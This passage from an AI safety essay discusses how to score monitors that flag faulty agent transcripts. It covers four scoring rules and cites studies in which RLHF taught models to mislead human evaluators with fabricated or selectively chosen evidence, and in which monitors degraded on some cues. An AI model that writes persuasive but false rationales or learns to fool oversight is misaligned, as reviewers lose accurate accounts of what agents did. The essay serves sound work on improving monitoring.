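If developers reward rationales that reviewers approve of, monitors may learn to write persuasive rationales instead of true ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen. They trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They rewarded it using scores from another model that imitated human ratings of such arguments.

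Training hardly improved the accuracy of the model's answers, but people who had three minutes to judge each one approved them 6 percentage points more often. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 65.1 percent of the time, up from 41.0 percent before training. Overall, 58.5 percent of their judgements were wrong, which is worse than chance. The model had learned, without anyone intending it, to select evidence misleadingly or make it up. In a similar experiment with computer programs, people accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often after training.

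The models were small by current standards, but *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that training with rewards for persuasion made even small models significantly more persuasive.

Merely instructing a model to be persuasive seems to have a weaker effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations did not clearly change people's accuracy (p = 0.44), but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions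 from wrong ones.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while an AI model tried to persuade them of an answer. Their accuracy rose when the model argued for right answers and fell when it argued for wrong ones.

A persuasive but false rationale would probably lead reviewers to confirm more flags, right or wrong, and to believe a false account of what the agent did. The objection therefore holds against rewarding reviewers' approval, but not against scoring rationales by whether they match the real fault. A monitor without access to the labels can't get credit for blaming step 22 by writing about it more convincingly.

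### Four scoring rules

Three of the possible rules are versions of one formula. With the detection rate d and the attribution rate a from earlier, and v as the credit for a correct flag with a wrong reason,

score = d × [a + (1 − a) × v].

Setting v to 1 scores detection only. Setting it to 0 gives credit only when the verdict and the reason are both right. A company can also set v to match the measured effect on its reviewers, using the ratio w/r from the earlier model, or it can report detection and attribution separately. The table applies these four rules to monitors A and B, using the architecture experiment's estimate of 0.80 as the measured effect.

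| Rule | Monitor A | Monitor B | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only (v = 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 | Automatic blocking |
| Weighted by effect on reviewers (v = 0.80) | 0.84 | 0.80 | Human triage |
| Credit only if both are right (v = 0) | 0.60 | 0.80 | Incident investigation, training |
| Detection and attribution reported separately | 0.90 and 0.67 | 0.80 and 1.00 | Published benchmarks |

Every rule also needs a false alarm rate, because the formula covers only harmful transcripts.

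Separate scores suit a published benchmark because its designers don't know how readers will use the monitors. Readers can calculate the other three scores from d and a, but they can't recover d and a from a single combined score. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* makes a similar case for reporting judges' abilities separately. On a set of difficult comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an adequate reason for 44.4 percent of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 83.3 percent, although the two are close in general capability. These figures cover only the verdicts each model got right, so a model that succeeds mainly on easy cases may get a misleadingly high rationale score. Comparing two monitors on the transcripts that both flagged would avoid this problem.

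### Matching the rule to the use

Monitors that block actions automatically should be chosen by their detection and false alarm rates, because a flag stops the agent whether or not the stated reason is right. Attribution is still worth checking occasionally, since wrong reasons may mean the monitor depends on an incidental cue.

For **human triage**, the weighted rule fits best because it accounts for what reviewers do with a flag, but it is also the hardest to apply. The ranking of monitors A and B reverses at v = 0.67, and the experiments with birds and buildings gave estimates of v both above and below 0.75, so a company shouldn't rely on those estimates to choose between similar monitors. It should measure how each monitor affects its own reviewers' accuracy, and include harmless transcripts so that monitors aren't rewarded just for being persuasive. Until then, it can compare the separate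 scores.

In an incident investigation, the company already knows or strongly suspects that something went wrong, so another correct verdict adds little. The company needs to know which step went wrong, with an accurate description of what happened there. It is reasonable to credit a monitor only when both its verdict and its reason are right, though a rationale that points to a step next to the fault should get most of the credit. A monitor that lists several candidate steps should also score well, because an investigator has time to check them all.

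In training, the reward should depend on both the verdict and the reason. When Wang and colleagues rewarded verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. When they rewarded reasons alone, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Multiplying the two rewards avoided both problems, and Shao and colleagues also multiplied them.

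Requiring a monitor to give a reason doesn't have the same effect as rewarding a correct one. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang and colleagues trained a monitor to report the type of misbehaviour with evidence and a rationale. They chose the training examples by whether the verdict was right and measured only detection. The monitor improved on most kinds of misleading cue but got worse when the cue was information the model wasn't supposed to use. On science questions with that cue, its score for avoiding both misses and false alarms fell from 81.5 to 52.7 out of 100.

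Multiplying the reward for a correct flag by the reward for a correct reason risks training the monitor to flag too few cases, because a correct flag with a wrong reason earns nothing. A developer can reduce that risk by keeping the penalty for false alarms low, or by giving partial credit for flags marked as not locating the fault. Testing the monitor on kinds of misbehaviour left out of training would show whether it flags too few cases.
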